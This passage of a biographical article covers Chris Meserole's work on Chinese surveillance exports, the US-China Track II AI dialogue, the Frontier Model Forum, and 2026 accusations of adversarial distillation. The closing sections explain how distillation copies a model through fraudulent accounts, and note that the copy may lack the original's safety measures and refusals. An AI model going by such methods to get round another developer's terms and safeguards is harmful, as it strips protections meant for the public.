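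Representative James McGovern asked whether American policy should focus on technologies or on particular countries. Meserole preferred a single policy on digital authoritarianism over separate reactions to China, Iran and others. He was most concerned about the five billion people outside China, the United States and Europe, whose digital infrastructure was still being built.

### From chip machines to privacy tools

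In 2020, Meserole mainly recommended ways to put pressure on China. He wanted Washington to press Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Indonesia and other Muslim countries to speak out about Xinjiang, and to seek access to camps and prisons for independent monitors. He also proposed international standards for the responsible use of AI, which the United States would have to follow in its own counter-terrorism. He suggested that democracies consider making their participation in the 2022 Beijing Olympics conditional on an end to mass repression.

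Meserole's most specific proposal was for the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The US Commerce Department had already restricted some Chinese companies' access to advanced American technology in October 2019 and May 2020 (USCIRF, 2020). The 2019 brief had proposed withholding processors and sensors, which a buyer can stockpile or replace with its own. Withholding the machines would also make it harder for China to produce replacements.

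By 2022, Meserole was mostly recommending changes within the American government. He proposed a temporary bipartisan commission on digital authoritarianism, a permanent office to publish information on governments' use of surveillance and its effects on human rights, and a review of how the offices for technology and religious freedom worked together. He also wanted diplomats to link freedom of religion with freedom of expression online. He called for more funding for privacy tools, such as VPNs and encrypted group video, and training for religious minorities in using them. These tools could help people regardless of which company had supplied their government's surveillance technology.

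Governments adopted the export controls most fully. The Netherlands had already been withholding its most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. After the United States imposed restrictions in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan introduced wider controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The United States adopted the Olympics proposal only in part, sending athletes but no official delegation. Congress did not create the commission before Meserole left Brookings.

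At the 2022 hearing, Meserole welcomed new limits on sales to China of Nvidia's graphics processors, which companies use to train AI models. The Commerce Department loosened chip controls in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of the Nvidia H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Meserole had been glad to see blocked.

He had said that such limits would not cripple China's development of software that identifies minorities, but would make it harder to do on a large scale. Even that may overstate their effect on surveillance. Meserole had argued in 2018 that face recognition was already useful to the police, and running a trained model takes far less computing than training one. Surveillance also depends on ordinary equipment. Peterson named Intel, Cisco, Seagate and Western Digital, as well as Nvidia, among the American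 suppliers linked to Chinese systems. Limits on the most advanced chips would not affect most hard drives and network equipment.

### Eighteen, eighty and 110 countries

According to the 2019 brief, at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems. In 2022 Meserole told Congress that China had sold its surveillance technology to more than 80 countries. The two figures come from different counts of roughly the same period, so the gap between them does not show that the technology's reach more than quadrupled in three years.

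Footnote 58 of the brief attributes the figure of 18 to a 2018 report by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. That report assessed only 65 countries, so it could not have given a world total. Footnote 34 of the 2022 statement cites Peterson's article on data fusion, which mentions "more than 80 countries" in passing. The number matches an earlier count by Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist who testified alongside Meserole in 2020.

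Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese policing and public security platforms since 2008. Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021) dates that total to late 2019. The figure Meserole used in 2022 was therefore probably almost three years old, and reflected adoption only a few months after the brief appeared.

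Weber (2019), in *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, published that September, counted even more countries. It lists 110 that had received Chinese or Russian means of controlling information. Weber included copied laws and techniques, as well as Chinese training for officials and journalists, so a country could be listed because its journalists had gone on a study trip to China. Of the 110 countries, 102 were counted for China and 28 for Russia, including 20 counted for both.

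| Countries | Who counted | Period | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Freedom House | 2018 | Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems, among 65 countries assessed |
| At least 80 | Greitens | 2008 to 2019 | Chinese platforms for policing and public security |
| 102 | Weber | To 2019 | Chinese technology, copied laws and techniques, or training |
| 28 | Weber | To 2019 | Russian technology, or copied laws and techniques |

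Greitens counted only platforms that combined sources such as cameras, police records and licence plates in a command centre, a stricter test than many other researchers used. A city that had only bought Chinese cameras did not qualify. Such purchases are common. USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns* cites an estimate that two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, have about 34% of the world market for surveillance cameras. Huawei said in 2018 that its "safe city" systems served more than 100 countries and regions, but it had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

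Greitens's data show growth, since most of the adoptions came in the last few years before 2020. But the total is cumulative and includes every country that has ever adopted a system, even if that system covers only one district or is no longer used.

### Do imports increase repression?

Greitens found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms. A country's level of democracy made little difference. These findings support both sides of the dispute over whether Chinese supply or local demand drives the trade.

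The Philippines shows how the two can combine. In 2018 its government agreed to build a 12,000-camera system with Huawei and a Chinese construction company, aiming to cut crime by 15%. Chinese finance made the project much easier to afford, as the Export-Import Bank of China was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos required, or 94%. Philippine legislators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would manage all the data.

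Greitens described rigorous evidence from outside China on the effects of surveillance technology as "thin to nonexistent". Companies advertised lower crime in Kenya and Ecuador, while critics pointed to political surveillance in Uganda, Zambia and Ecuador. The same system could both reduce crime and be used for political surveillance.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) later tested more systematically how the trade varies with the buyer's political system. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, they collected 1,636 deals in face recognition technology between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers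 and 2.4 with American ones.

Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. They measured whether China traded each type of good with a country at all, adjusting for the country's distance from China and the size of its economy. China's exports of surveillance AI were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points more than its other advanced exports were. American exports showed no such skew. The estimate for China is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points, but it barely changed when they accounted for Chinese aid.

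This is compatible with Greitens's finding that China sells to many democracies. Beraja and colleagues also found that China's deals split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. The political lean appears only when these deals are compared with China's sales of other advanced goods.

They also found that autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies did not. Imports had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that unrest led to the purchases. Other advanced imports from China did not rise in those years. The measure of unrest is crude, however, because it comes from automated coding of news reports and includes demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

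The evidence on what happens after a purchase is weaker. Imports during unrest coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, measured by factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. But the cameras may not have caused the decline, as Weiss's objection to the 2019 brief implies. These measures also do not include how many people the government watched or arrested. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no similar decline, which suggests that the technology alone does not undermine elections.

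The study is therefore stronger evidence that governments under pressure want Chinese surveillance technology than that the technology makes them more repressive. This somewhat supports Meserole's concern about sales to countries like Iran, and it also supports the view that political trouble at home creates much of the demand.

Companies announce only some of their deals. In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells systems for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. Its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The leak showed that a Chinese company was selling something close to the Great Firewall, which had been much harder to establish from public announcements. In Pakistan, however, the Chinese system took over from a Western one, supplied by Sandvine,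 a company founded in Canada.

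## Talks with Chinese experts and the move to the Frontier Model Forum

In his 2018 essay on the security dilemma, Meserole wanted the United States and China to share information about the AI technology they restricted. He later helped start a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts from the two countries meet regularly without representing their governments. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since October 2019.

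### How the talks began

In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted a conference with a session on AI governance. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, recalled that Brookings then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about holding US-China talks. The first round took place that October. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams usually met in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic.

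At an online event in January 2025, Meserole explained why he had wanted the talks. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who moderated, introduced him as one of the main people behind them. Brookings published the transcript as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

Meserole said people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race at the time. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many of them that AI was improving very quickly. The two governments did not trust each other much and rarely discussed the subject. Meserole feared the kind of security dilemma he had described in 2018. Talks would let both sides explain their intentions and how they understood the technology.

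He started with only two countries because rules on nuclear weapons had begun as understandings between the superpowers and then spread, and he hoped rules on AI would do the same. The comparison is limited because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what software a weapon runs. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, described a similar problem in cyberspace, where states accuse each other of breaking norms because they have no good way to verify behaviour.

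### Memos, war games and a glossary

The participants agreed to keep the talks private and published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this reduced the pressure on them. He also valued the dinners and side conversations, which had built personal relationships before the pandemic forced the teams online.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those on how AI can fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and they may cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew the dangers, which weakened the case for rushing.

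The talks could not remove every reason to rush military AI into use, because a government that knows a system is unreliable may still deploy it for fear of losing a war. The experts also could not show what their armed forces were doing. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said that the United States had published policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents.

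Schneider wrote scenarios for the teams to discuss, including the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon. She did not reveal which country had made the mistake, so that neither team had to defend its own government. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The teams took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

They also found that they defined the same terms differently. Suppose one government calls a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch, while another includes any weapon that selects its own targets. Both could promise to ban autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether the ban covers most armed drones.

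The teams therefore began a glossary. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They set out side by side the definitions that each government's agencies had published, instead of writing common ones. Xiao said they drew encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that five nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work.

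The glossary appeared in August 2024. By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026).

### How much credit the talks deserve

By spring 2024 the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including its rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over nuclear weapons when they met in Lima.

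Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, mentioned the Lima agreement with pride at the 2025 event. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, traced it to the glossary. The experts formed their view first, but neither speaker explained how it reached the presidents. The United States had also committed to human control of nuclear launches in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The talks may have shown American officials that China would accept the principle, or made it easier for Chinese officials to accept it. Either would be a contribution, though smaller than Forrest claimed.

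In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, another American participant, spoke with Hass about the limits of such talks. He said that experts could explore ideas while governments remained free to deny any connection to the results. That deniability makes frank discussion easier but the talks' influence hard to trace.

The experts' work may have helped make official talks on AI possible, but the talks themselves are evidence against giving the experts too much credit. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a government dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Although the Track II dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, Hass called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

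In May 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new government dialogue on AI. This time, Hass wanted officials to settle the agenda before they met. He and Edelman thought AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists were promising subjects, because both governments feared them.

The Lima principle leaves much undecided. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in the report by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic. A human could therefore make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system. Sun wanted the two countries to examine each step in the use of nuclear weapons and agree where AI was unacceptable.

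Xiao said at the 2025 event that new sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold. This complicates Meserole's recommendations, which included both export controls and communication with China. A government can still pursue both, since the talks continued after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022.

Meserole had left Brookings before the teams published the glossary and before the Lima meeting. He said in 2025 that he had taken part in 11 rounds, which would include some after his departure. The record supports crediting him with helping to start the talks and shape their early methods, more than with any agreement between the governments.

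### The appointment in 2023

On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named Meserole the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded that July. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists four aims: to advance research on AI safety, identify the best safety practices, share knowledge with governments and others outside the industry, and support the use of AI on major social problems.

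Meserole said at the time that people needed to better understand how to safely develop and evaluate the most powerful models. He gave Congress a fuller reason in June 2026, when he recalled believing that the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about what frontier models could do (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He had made much the same case for talks with China, but at the Forum the information was to come from companies.

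The companies announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million at the same time as the appointment. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The fund would support independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and better methods of red teaming, in which people probe a system for harmful behaviour. The companies chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer the fund, though experts from AI companies were to sit on the fund's advisory committee. In his 2026 testimony, Meserole put the Forum's total funding for research and evaluations at more than $10 million, about the sum announced in 2023.

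### The Forum's work and its independence

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. The early briefs covered basic matters such as how to measure the computing power used in training. Later ones covered biological misuse, the security of AI agents, and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

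In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. It covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The agreement is the closest parallel to Meserole's earlier work, because competitors have to reveal things they would normally keep to themselves. Outsiders can judge the Forum's briefs, but they cannot easily tell how much the companies disclose to one another.

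Critics of such bodies argue that an organisation cannot effectively check the companies that fund it. When the companies founded the Forum, Confino (2023) reported a related worry that they might help write lax rules that would benefit them. Fagan, whom Confino interviewed, thought policymakers were responsible for preventing this and that nobody should expect the Forum to police its own influence.

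Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that he would not advocate particular measures, because he wanted the Forum's information to remain credible. The Forum can still influence rules by contributing to technical standards, as Meserole said it did, and its members can lobby for themselves.

In his testimony, he also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. These requests may be sensible, but they also suit the Forum's members.

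Meserole's answer therefore addresses whether lawmakers can trust what the Forum tells them. It does not show that the Forum would publish evidence damaging to a member or could make a member delay an unsafe model. In 2023 the Forum promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives. Its published news list up to July 2026 includes no announcement of one, though the Forum may have set up the board without a separate announcement.

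Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since planned a standards organisation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they were modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but it works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such a regulator, the new organisation would face the same objection as the Forum.

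FAS still listed Meserole as the Forum's executive director in September 2026, and it has given him an AI Impact Award for his work in industry. His June testimony remains his fullest public statement of the year. Much of what he warned about foreign governments in it concerned adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, collected in violation of that company's terms of service.

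### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a "student". A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and the rest to other words. A company distilling its own model can train the student to match all these probabilities, but an outsider usually sees only the finished answer.

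The outsider can still collect many questions and answers and train the student to reproduce them. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's word. If the student gave "Canberra" only 10%, the penalty is about 2.3, and it falls to about 0.7 if training raises that probability to 50%. Repeated over millions of answers, these small adjustments can transfer skills such as writing code or solving problems in steps.

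Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build commercial competitors to the original model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* distinguished authorised distillation from covert copying and warned that a copy may gain the original model's abilities without its safety measures. A model trained only on the original's useful answers, for example, has little chance to learn which requests the original would refuse.

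### The accusations against Chinese companies

The Forum published that brief on 23 February 2026. On the same day Anthropic, a Forum member, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges (about four-fifths) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

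The figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious in any single account. Anthropic looked for similar requests across many accounts. It said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their systems, which helps explain why competitors would share information.

One of Anthropic's findings relates to Meserole's earlier work on digital authoritarianism. DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer users away from censored topics. If so, a Chinese company was using an American model to improve Chinese censorship. Anthropic also warned that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for mass surveillance, but gave no example.

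Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copied answers improved their models. Measuring that would require comparing similar models trained with and without those answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese distillation attempts. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's version of the report, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). An unnamed source said US officials believed that unauthorised distillation cost American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. The companies therefore have a large commercial reason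 to stop it as well as a safety one.

In his testimony, Meserole asked for antitrust guidance. Companies may need to tell each other which accounts look suspicious, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer could be accused of an illegal boycott. Meserole said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He warned that state-linked hackers could use copied abilities against the United States, and that anyone could misuse a distilled model once its developer released it openly.

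Distillation also undermines Meserole's 2018 distinction between using AI, which he would have left fairly free, and producing it. A company that can use a strong model at scale can collect its outputs and train its own model on them. Anthropic still supported controls on chips, because both distillation and ordinary training require computing power. But if Anthropic is right about the scale of copying, limits on hardware are not enough to restrict the production of AI while leaving its use fairly free.

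The US government took up the companies' complaint. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, The Next Web reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, but did not accuse it of directing the companies.

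In April, China's foreign ministry called the accusations "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* provides a translation of the statement. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers also used the technique, and threatened countermeasures.

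The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, but the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry's flat denial is also hard to reconcile with later evidence. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Because these documents come from China, they support the general accusation independently of the American companies' claims, but they do not confirm Anthropic's figures for each company.
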